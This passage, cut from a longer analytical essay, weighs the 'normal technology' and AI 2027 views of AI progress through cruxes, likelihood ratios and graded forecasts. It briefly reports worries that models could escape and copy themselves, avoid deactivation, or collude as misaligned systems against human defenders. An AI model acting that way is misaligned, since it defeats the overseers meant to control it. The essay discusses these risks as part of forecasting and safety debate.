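| Consumer software | 0 | 0 | 5 years |

The more closely a past case resembles AI, the more it should count. To measure this, we add up the differences between its scores and AI's, call the total *d*, and give the case a weight of

exp(−2*d*).

A case with the same scores as AI gets a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks quickly as the differences grow. The forecast for AI is the weighted mean of the cases' lags.

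Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might score AI 0.9 on reorganisation and 0 on autonomy. Electrification then differs from AI by 0.1 and gets a weight of 0.82, while consumer software differs by 0.9 and gets 0.17, which gives a forecast of about 34 years. Someone who thinks AI fits easily into existing work might score it 0.3 on reorganisation. Electrification's weight then falls to 0.25, consumer software's rises to 0.55, and the forecast falls to about 16 years. So far the method works as hoped, because a disagreement about one score changes the forecast by a sensible amount.

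Now suppose the second person also decides that AI will be fully autonomous and raises that score from 0 to 1. The forecast stays at 16 years, even though this change should matter a great deal. Both past cases score 0 on autonomy, so both move away from AI by the same amount, and both weights shrink by the same factor of exp(−2), or about 0.14. A weighted mean depends only on the ratio between the weights, so the common factor cancels. The change shows up only in the total weight, which falls from 0.80 to 0.11 because neither past case is now much like AI. A careful forecaster would become less certain of the 16-year forecast, but the method gives her no basis for a shorter or longer one.

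The autonomy score affects the forecast only if the table contains a case with some autonomy. Suppose we add a hypothetical autonomous workforce, which needs no reorganisation, scores 1 on autonomy and has a lag of two years.

| AI's scores | Forecast from the two past cases | Forecast after adding the autonomous workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation 0.9, autonomy 0 | 34 years | 33 years |
| Reorganisation 0.9, autonomy 1 | 34 years | 16 years |
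| Reorganisation 0.3, autonomy 0 | 16 years | 15 years |
| Reorganisation 0.3, autonomy 1 | 16 years | 4 years |

The new case barely affects the forecast of someone who scores AI's autonomy at 0, but it largely determines the forecast of someone who scores autonomy at 1 and reorganisation at 0.3. That person's forecast also depends heavily on a lag we made up. If we had assumed that laws and public resistance would delay an autonomous workforce for 30 years, the last forecast in the table would be about 28 years instead of 4.

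The dispute about autonomy is therefore largely about which cases belong in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor can object that the autonomous workforce is imaginary and that nobody should base a forecast on it. The *AI 2027* team can object that leaving it out amounts to assuming that autonomy makes no difference. Both objections are fair, and the two sides share no historical case that would settle the matter.

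People have suggested candidates, but each has an obvious problem. The human species is autonomous enough, but no other species built or deployed us. Bureaucracies act on a large scale, but with people at every step. Immigration may be the closest example of general, independent workers arriving in an economy in large numbers. Before 1914, American factories hired many immigrants without reorganising first, which favours a short lag. But voters and politicians then sharply restricted immigration. David and Wright argue that factories reorganised partly because labour then became expensive. A large supply of cheap AI workers might therefore let some firms delay reorganising.

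### Which features should count?

The choice of attributes is as open to dispute as the choice of cases. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means very little until someone specifies in what respect. At an airport, for example, a bystander might group luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and none of them would be wrong about which bags are alike.

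The psychologist Amos Tversky turned this into a theory in a 1977 paper, *Features of Similarity*. He treated similarity as a balance between the features two things share and those only one of them has, with weights that depend on the situation. He also showed that judgements of similarity change with the other items on the list. When he asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, people often chose Sweden, because Poland drew attention to the division between communist and non-communist countries. When Norway replaced Poland, geography stood out instead, and most people chose Hungary. Adding an autonomous workforce to a list of technologies may have a similar effect, because readers would notice a feature they could ignore when every case scored 0.

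We can illustrate Goodman's point by adding a third attribute to the invented numbers: whether users need new physical equipment. Electrification scores 1, because a factory needed motors and wiring. Consumer software scores 0, and so does AI, which people can use on the phones and computers they already own. Nobody in this debate would contest those scores. Yet adding them cuts the forecast for the person who scored AI 0.9 on reorganisation and 0 on autonomy from 34 years to 19, even though that person's view of AI hasn't changed.

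One way to limit this freedom is to count only features that plausibly caused the delay in earlier cases. The three obstacles in Damron's study are a reasonable start. Two of them apply only weakly to most people who want to use a chatbot, since a subscription costs little and they already have network access. The third, money already sunk into older ways of working, seems to apply to AI too, given the small gains in older projects at the company in He and colleagues' study. By this test, AI should spread faster than electric motors did, but past investment should still slow it, as it did when factory owners kept their shafts and belts. The test can't be applied to autonomy, because no earlier general-purpose technology had enough of it to show whether it shortens the delay.

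## Which disagreements would change the conclusion if settled?

The two sides dispute nearly every score, but some disputes matter much more than others. A crux is a disputed claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Suppose a couple are arguing about whether to buy a house beside a river. Flooding is a crux for him, because he would agree to buy the house if he were sure it didn't flood, but not for her, because she would buy it either way. They also disagree about the kitchen, but neither would change their decision over it. A surveyor's report could end the argument only if it convinced him that the house doesn't flood.

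Self-improvement is a crux for Alexander in the AI Futures Project reply, but Narayanan and Kapoor say in the AI as Normal Technology guide that it isn't one for them. They think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. For that reason, they say that people who warmed to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against their view.

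Yet they admit that its success would make them more likely to be wrong, so whether it succeeds is at least a weak crux for them, though they don't say how far success would lower their confidence. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

### A workshop that failed to find the disagreement

The joint statement of November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, grew out of a workshop that CSET hosted that July. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none, because the sides' predictions for the next few years overlapped so much. Carlini then wrote a first draft of what they agreed on, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

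One of the two agreements that matter most here is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI, because people whose tasks it takes over can probably switch to other tasks, and automating part of AI research won't dramatically speed up AI research as a whole.

Both sides also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all. Strong AGI would match the best people at learning and adapting, so it would also be better than displaced workers at the new tasks they might otherwise move to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

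Both sides agree that a great deal depends on whether strong AGI arrives soon, but each adds a qualification. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it spends a long time matching top people at most jobs but not all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework could still help if strong AGI came gradually, although they regard that outcome as too distant to plan for.

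### How much depends on strong AGI

Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose both sides think there is a 95% chance of radical change within ten years if strong AGI arrives in that time, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If someone gives strong AGI a probability of *q*, their overall chance of radical change is

0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*).

Someone who gives strong AGI a 60% chance gets 59%, while someone who gives it a 3% chance gets about 8%. They agree on everything else, so the 51-point gap comes entirely from the chance of strong AGI. If they learned whether it would arrive, they would agree on 95% if it would and 5% if it wouldn't.

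The same formula shows why the two sides might sincerely name different cruxes. The table changes one of the shared assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Radical change, for someone who gives strong AGI 60% | Radical change, for someone who gives it 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Both original assumptions | 59% | 8% |
| Strong AGI causes radical change only 50% of the time | 32% | 6% |
| Radical change has a 20% chance even without strong AGI | 65% | 22% |

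People who expect strong AGI have good reason to argue about what it would do, because the answer could nearly halve their forecast. The answer hardly changes the forecast of people who don't expect strong AGI, so they should care more about whether weaker AI could transform the world by itself, and should find a long discussion of superintelligence somewhat irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to Alexander in roughly this way.

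### How the diffusion score comes back in

The speed of diffusion still matters even though the sides agree that early strong AGI would be abnormal, because Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for thinking strong AGI unlikely depends on it. They say in the Asterisk statement that nobody will develop strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models. They expect it to require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. If they are right, hospitals and law firms that are slow to adopt AI also slow the development of strong AGI, because AI can't learn their work until they start using it.

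This position combines a definition with a causal claim. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, separates these two kinds of premise from each other and from factual and moral ones. Someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and still believe that a laboratory could build a system that would meet it almost immediately after release. The conclusion that strong AGI will come slowly depends on the causal claim that a system can't learn enough inside a laboratory.

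We can divide the chance of strong AGI in the same way. If we ignore every other route to strong AGI, suppose both sides think there is a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research within ten years. The *AI 2027* team might give an 85% chance that automated research would lead to strong AGI without long delays in the outside world, while Narayanan and Kapoor might give 4%. Multiplying these by 70% gives about 60% and 3%, the figures we started with.

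If AI research then became fully automated, the estimates would rise to 85% and 4%. The two sides would be further apart than before, even though Alexander's crux had been settled in his favour. They would come closer only if automated research also made Narayanan and Kapoor doubt their 4%. Their admission suggests that it would, and knowing by how much would help a great deal.

### What would change Narayanan's mind?

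Cotra and Narayanan discussed this causal claim in their 2025 debate. Cotra asked about transfer, in which an AI applies what it learned from one kind of task to another. Laboratories can generate unlimited practice on games and code. She suggested that after ten million practice runs on video games, an AI might need only ten thousand real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million.

Narayanan agreed that this was the right thing to watch. He said it would count heavily against the idea of a speed limit if AI could generalise from games to open-ended work, or if developers could build highly realistic simulations. The most convincing experiment would be to develop, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or interviewing a client and then drafting an effective legal complaint. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an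 agent reliable enough to plan a wedding but far too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't think cost will remain a barrier for long.

He illustrated his doubts with rock-paper-scissors. He would let a new model go first, so he saw its move and won every time. When he asked one why he was so good, it congratulated him on reading robot minds. Its training had covered the rules, but it missed that players in a chat take turns. He found that o3-mini, a newer model, recognized that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still got the turns confused. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the game is weak evidence of what AI can do now. But it shows how an AI might be trained on a great deal of information about a task and still miss something obvious about its situation.

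Cotra thought such failures might instead arise because AI lacks only one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once it had those, it could become reliable in many kinds of work at about the same time, and developers wouldn't have to collect large amounts of data for each. Narayanan replied that he expected unreliability to take a long time to fix, but that this wasn't "logically required".

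She also asked him to imagine that outsiders could see everything inside the AI companies and found AI doing the work of team leaders, handling purchases and moving large amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. But he had said earlier in the conversation that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual, whatever happened inside AI companies.

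The two statements are consistent if he cares more about whether AI can handle many kinds of responsibility than about how fast the companies do research. An AI that managed a company's purchases well, without having practised in a thousand other companies, would be evidence of transfer. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads don't meet this standard, because they cover only research.

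An AI company has its own lawyers, accountants and offices, so it can give its models some real-world feedback without having to win customers. That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's line between the laboratory and the world less clear. Cotra's main fear was that companies would concentrate on speeding up their own research and put little effort into products, so the outside world would see few effects until late. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believed that much of the learning had to happen through products, and that the companies had already had to work much harder on products than they wanted to.

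### Changing one score at a time

The dispute about transfer is about generality, or at least the part of generality that matters most here. If Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a chatbot could hold a sensible conversation on any subject, they could keep their conclusion, since someone would still have to turn it into a product for each kind of work. If they accepted that AI could learn a new job in a laboratory nearly as well as on the job, they would lose their main reason for thinking that strong AGI must be slow. *AI 2027* would need a slower forecast if AI never learned to do this.

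Alexander calls self-improvement the key disagreement, but changing its score would affect when he expects AI to break with the past more than whether he expects it to. Without a fast self-improvement loop, his dates would no longer make sense. But he argues in the AI Futures Project reply that people should start preparing even if transformative AI were 25 to 200 years away, because it would then be a problem for their children. He compares this with climate change and antibiotic resistance, which he thinks earlier generations should have tackled sooner.

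If ordinary firms reorganised around AI within five years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their prediction that diffusion will take decades. They could still say that people were in control and that AI was like electricity but spread faster. Alexander could accept that hospitals and courts will take thirty years to adopt AI without changing his conclusion, because his argument doesn't depend on them. But he would have to change that conclusion if those slow institutions held knowledge that the AI laboratories needed and couldn't get elsewhere.

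The ceiling on AI's performance matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor than to Alexander. If they gave up the claim that there is one, their case for human control would be far weaker, but much of their economic argument would survive, because a superhuman lawyer would still have to wait for a judge. A ceiling doesn't reassure Alexander. Even if superintelligence is impossible, he expects AI that matches the brightest people, works many times faster, and can be copied at will by companies. The joint definition of strong AGI also requires AI only to match top humans.

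On autonomy, Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. So evidence that an AI can act alone wouldn't by itself change his mind. He relies on defences outside the AI, including other AI systems, and expects them to improve as attackers do. Cotra doubted this, because misaligned systems might cooperate against people instead of keeping each other in check. Alexander shares her worry, and writes that there is no defence if the attacker's and defender's AIs are both misaligned. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can trust the defending systems, which a high score for autonomy doesn't measure.

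A low score for autonomy would be a bigger problem for the forecast in *AI 2027*. If people had to keep checking each step of AI research, they would limit its pace, and the fast loop in which AI speeds up AI research wouldn't start.

Strong AGI, as the two sides define it, requires autonomy, generality and top human performance all at once, so a low score on any one of them rules it out. This would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if the three were independent, because someone who gave each an 80% chance would then get only 51% for all three together. But if the same cause produced all three, they would tend to arrive together, and the chance of getting all of them could be as high as 80%. The *AI 2027* team thinks automated research would be such a cause, so for them self-improvement matters mostly because it raises the other scores.

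### Why near-term evidence may settle little

The most systematic attempt to find cruxes about AI took place in spring 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The two groups disagreed about the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

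The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, for example, said they did so because politicians and the public had started giving the risk more attention after GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts stayed so different.

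Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts a lot. To test a question, each participant forecast the catastrophe twice, once assuming a yes and once assuming a no. The Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *adversarial-collab*. One of the best questions was whether ARC Evals (now METR) would find dangerous forms of autonomy in AI, such as the ability to avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

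One of their examples helps explain why the figure is so low. A concerned person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. Both think some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the concerned person's forecast falls to 6.2% and the sceptic's rises to 3.37%, so the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to about 3. If it doesn't, their forecasts move to 29.7% and 0.41%, and the gap grows to about 29. The average gap, weighted by the 20% and 80% chances of the two outcomes, is still 24 points.

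Both people would learn something from the event, but on average it wouldn't bring them closer. The same is true of any event that both sides think equally likely, because one outcome may bring them together but the other will drive them apart, and the two effects at best cancel out. A question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides expect different answers. Strong AGI is an ideal question by this standard, since one side puts its probability at 60% and the other at 3%, but it may take a decade to answer. The workshop didn't find strong near-term disagreements, which makes it less likely that the dispute can be settled soon.

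The two groups in the forecasting project held assumptions similar to those in the present dispute, although the project was about catastrophe and most of the sceptics were generalists with no particular commitment to the normal-technology view. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust. *On different worldviews*, a blog post by a reader whose views are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, makes much the same point about their dispute with *AI 2027*, and calls their view something like a null hypothesis.

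The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Sceptics who gave catastrophe by 2100 a tiny chance still saw a substantial chance that AI would eventually do great harm.

### Can the scores be mixed?

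Some writers accept one half of Narayanan and Kapoor's view and reject the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises their essay and agrees that the economy looks normal so far, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace. Ethan Zuckerman notes in *Prospect* that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired many more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted their decline. But Zuckerman also calls AI's behaviour deeply abnormal, because it can go wrong in ways that no earlier technology did. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but denies that this is the important question.

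Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk. He thinks AI can pose dangers that even its developers don't expect, and that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They explain that their claim about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their claim about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

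They agree with Thompson that misuse is a real danger, and they expect under-defended places such as schools, hospitals and power grids to be at risk. They disagree mainly about the remedy. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated a harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. For example, automated programs have for years been better at finding security flaws than any unaided person. Governments left these programs freely available, and defenders made them a standard tool.

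Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting the best private AI models depends on how far behind them freely downloadable models are. They say the gap is only months, so restrictions gain little time. In their debate, Cotra had asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to control the materials they needed, but could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and freely available models weren't competitive with the best ones. If those models fell years behind, restrictions would gain much more time, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to reject Thompson's policy.

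Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders is a separate crux. Narayanan told Cotra that he would consider slowing AI down if attackers gained an increasing advantage as models improved. To measure whether this was happening, he wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one run until 2016 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The answer doesn't depend on strong AGI, because an attack with an ordinary model could do great damage even if offices and factories were still adapting to AI as slowly as they did to electricity.

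A mixed position like Thompson's is therefore coherent on misuse. It is harder to maintain on self-improvement, which he also takes seriously, citing Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of it by the end of 2028. His evidence about growth and jobs describes current AI, which the *AI 2027* team agrees is still normal, so it doesn't commit him to expecting decades of slow change if strong AGI arrives. He would contradict himself only if he predicted strong AGI within a few years and also expected the economy to take decades to change.

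A person can be unsure which worldview is right without mixing the two, which Narayanan and Kapoor warn against. In the invented example, someone who gives strong AGI a 30% chance would give radical change a 32% chance. This person expects a world much like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, with about a one-in-three chance of a very different one, rather than a world partway between the two.

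## What evidence would move each side?

Someone who gives strong AGI a 30% chance should change that figure only in response to news that is more likely under one view than the other. Suppose the road outside is wet one morning, and you wonder whether it rained or a street-cleaning lorry went past. The wet road isn't evidence for either explanation over the other, because you would expect it in both cases. Wet car roofs would be strong evidence of rain, because the lorry sprays only the road.

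The likelihood ratio turns this into a number. It is the probability of an observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader gives the transformative-AI view a 10% chance and the normal-technology view 90%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns of an event that had a 50% chance of happening if the transformative-AI view is right and a 10% chance if the normal-technology view is right. The event was five times as likely under the transformative-AI view, so her odds become 5 to 9, and her 10% rises to 5/14, or about 36%. If the event was equally likely under both views, she should stay at 10%, however remarkable it was.

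Neither camp has published most of the probabilities this calculation needs, so any ratio for the AI dispute is a guess. Even a guess is useful, because to make one, people have to ask what the other side expected.

### The predictions that both camps made

In their joint statement in Asterisk, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028, AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought a single system might do this without separate tuning for each test, and that AI might saturate even ARC-AGI-3.

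This prediction is on or ahead of schedule. GPT-6 Astra has nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in one of the two harnesses that the ARC Prize Foundation used. This success hardly favors either view, because both camps expected it, but they disagree about what would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team treats a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

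Both camps said only that they wouldn't be much surprised if AI still failed to book flights, file taxes or schedule meetings in 2029, so continued failure would fit both views fairly well. Success would be more informative, because the *AI 2027* team expects developers to fix these flaws sooner. If that team gave AI a 50% chance of doing such errands reliably by 2029 and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 20%, success would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and would raise the reader's credence in the *AI 2027* view from 10% to about 22%.

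So far reliability has improved slowly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His team's 10 to 12 measures covered whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways someone can undo. He gave the talk in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. It would help to have a group with no stake in the theory check the result.

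The long agent runs that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues discuss already cast doubt on the prediction that AI wouldn't work alone for long periods before strong AGI. But neither camp gave that prediction a probability, so nobody can calculate which should be more surprised.

### Has AI already discovered new science?

The statement also predicts that in early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, both famous subjects in pure mathematics.

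Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but specialists still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one mathematicians care about and that nobody had proved it before. Doing this for 722 manuscripts will take a long time.

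If a good share of the results survive, the prediction may have failed more than two years early. That depends on what "independently" means. A model that proves a theorem someone else has posed is independent in one sense, but a scientist also has to find questions worth asking. Narayanan had already argued in his July keynote that AI is much better at work that can be verified. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics, but thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries.

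Both camps made this prediction, but with different confidence, so its failure could still be evidence for one view over the other. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Suppose that team gave independent discovery by then a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 10%. The reader's 10% would then fall to about 7% if the prediction holds (a likelihood ratio of 60/90) and rise to about 31% if it fails (a ratio of 4).

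### Could anything refute the normal-technology view?

A critic could say the normal-technology view can't be tested, because it is right if change is slow and no longer applies if change becomes sudden. In his keynote, Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He and Kapoor also tell readers not to change their minds over GPT-5 or the next breakthrough, and in their AI as Normal Technology guide they describe the thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers.

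The remark about GPT-5 is more reasonable than it sounds. If a breakthrough would count against a view, the absence of one must count at least slightly in its favour. Narayanan and Kapoor count neither as evidence about their view, in effect giving each new model a likelihood ratio of 1. This is consistent with their claim, which is about how fast the world absorbs AI.

But proponents of the normal-technology view can't keep every likelihood ratio at 1, because they admit that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of achieving it by 2030 if the transformative-AI view is right and a 20% chance if the normal-technology view is right. Achieving it by then would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the transformative-AI view. A breakthrough that clearly brought it closer should also count against the normal-technology view, though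 by less, and each year without recursive self-improvement should count slightly in that view's favor.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that could prove wrong, including some about strong AGI, forecasting and persuasion. In the keynote, Narayanan says AI self-improvement is achievable in the lab but won't immediately put people out of work. If a company showed that its AI had built a better successor and employment collapsed two years later, he would clearly have been wrong.

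That test needs a definition of self-improvement that both camps accept beforehand. Narayanan points out that the term could mean an AI that suggests small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". It could also mean an AI that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. If a company achieved the weak version and nobody lost a job, that would be almost no evidence about the strong version.

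His view on timing also seems to have changed. In September 2025, he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. By July 2026, he was asking his audience to suppose that a company achieved it within a year, and arguing that superintelligence wouldn't follow automatically. He can consistently keep his conclusion, because it never depended on the earlier judgement. But anyone who was persuaded partly because self-improvement seemed remote should now be somewhat less persuaded.

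The more serious difficulty is how long the tests take. In his interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls someone now famous in Silicon Valley who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. It took only eighteen months to show that this was wrong. Rapid change could disprove Narayanan's forecast that the transition will take decades, but nobody can confirm it before the 2040s. Each year without rapid change until then is only weak evidence for his forecast, because the *AI 2027* team also expects fairly quiet years before strong AGI.

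### How well is AI 2027 doing?

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives many dates and numbers, and the AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, the project raised this to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo uses about 75%. The project had also dropped some older predictions from the list, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the increase doesn't show that AI sped up by that much.

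The authors use the pace to predict when AI will reach a milestone they call the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They calculate that AI would reach this point in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches it about 20 months after starting in April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

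One early prediction shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on the test. *AI 2027* forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September and calls this remarkably close. The forecast was five months old at the end of August, so a delay of about a month added a fifth to the wait. OpenAI later found faulty tests in the benchmark, so a model that always wrote a correct fix might have scored only about 84%, and reaching 85% could have taken some luck or memorised answers.

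The scenario's clearest misses are political and social. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese Communist Party would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. The authors think they would probably have heard if this had happened. They also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by now, but they doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI qualifies, because neither is secure against AI agents. They call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error because the survey they chose shows no increase, though they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey. They did better on the gap between Chinese and American models, which they predicted would be six months and now estimate at about seven.

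In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate". His predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as he conceded. They take this as a sign that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. Revenue is an exception that counts somewhat against their view, since *AI 2027* forecast it well.

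A good grade is also stronger evidence against people who expected AI to stall than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected capabilities to keep rising. If the observed pace was 50% likely under the transformative-AI view and 40% likely under the normal-technology view, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, which would raise the reader's probability for the transformative-AI view from 10% to about 12%.

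The automated coder would be much better evidence. Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. No building firm would dismiss all its crane operators to keep its cranes, because the cranes would stand idle. If an AI company would dismiss all its engineers to keep its AI, those engineers would no longer be operating the machine in Narayanan's sense. But no company has to make this choice, so outsiders would have to rely on what insiders said they would do.

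### Forecasts that move

The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts in both directions. During 2025, its members moved their median dates for strong AGI later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update shortened the team's timelines slightly. Forecasters should change their minds as evidence comes in, so these revisions aren't evasive in themselves.

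If strong AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that would be only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's view. Suppose Kokotajlo originally gave it a 40% chance of arriving by then. Its absence would have a 60% chance on his view and a nearly 100% chance on Narayanan and Kapoor's, a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. A reader who had given Kokotajlo's view a 10% chance of being right would lower that to about 6%. Alexander's forecast in the AI Futures Project reply is broader. He expects a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years of 2025, so the absence of one wouldn't refute his forecast until 2035.

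The August update makes the forecasts harder to refute in another way, because they now apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The team had previously been unclear about this condition, and thinks using it is more informative than guessing how much governments will slow AI down. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. If the automated coder is late, the team could blame the pauses, and its critics would need to know how many months of delay the pauses caused.

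The update also contains a forecast that people can test much sooner. It concerns coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts this at 2 now and expects the automated coder when it reaches 20. He assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

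or until about May 2028. On the way, uplift should reach about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. A flat reading through 2027 would count heavily against this forecast.

The weak point is the starting value for uplift. The AI Futures Project told a reader, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift." Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's range, as a rough lower bound, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move the forecast for the automated coder to spring 2030, and starting from 4 would move it to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have had to lower their figure for early 2025, which they chose before an earlier METR study suggested that AI was slowing developers down.

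Kokotajlo is encouraged that uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons all give similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if the three methods were independent. All three feed into the same model of AI progress, and the same few people chose the inputs. Those people acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Early warnings and open-world tests

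Both camps want better measurements of the present. Narayanan lists uplift studies as the measure for the innovation stage, so a reliable estimate of coding uplift would help both him and the *AI 2027* team. The main obstacle is access, because the engineers whose uplift matters most work at a few secretive companies.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to expand the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs benchmarks on AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents had become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think that level of capability is necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient. They say that reaching it would test their claims about barriers outside the technology much more severely.

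HAL's results could therefore set the date from which to measure diffusion. Suppose its team announced in 2028 that agents could do most of a paralegal's work. If law firms still had the same staff and charged the same prices in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor's high score for the difficulty of diffusion would look right. If half of all paralegals had lost their jobs by 2030, it would look badly wrong. Without an agreed starting date, the two sides could disagree about whether a slow change meant that adoption was slow or that the AI wasn't good enough yet.

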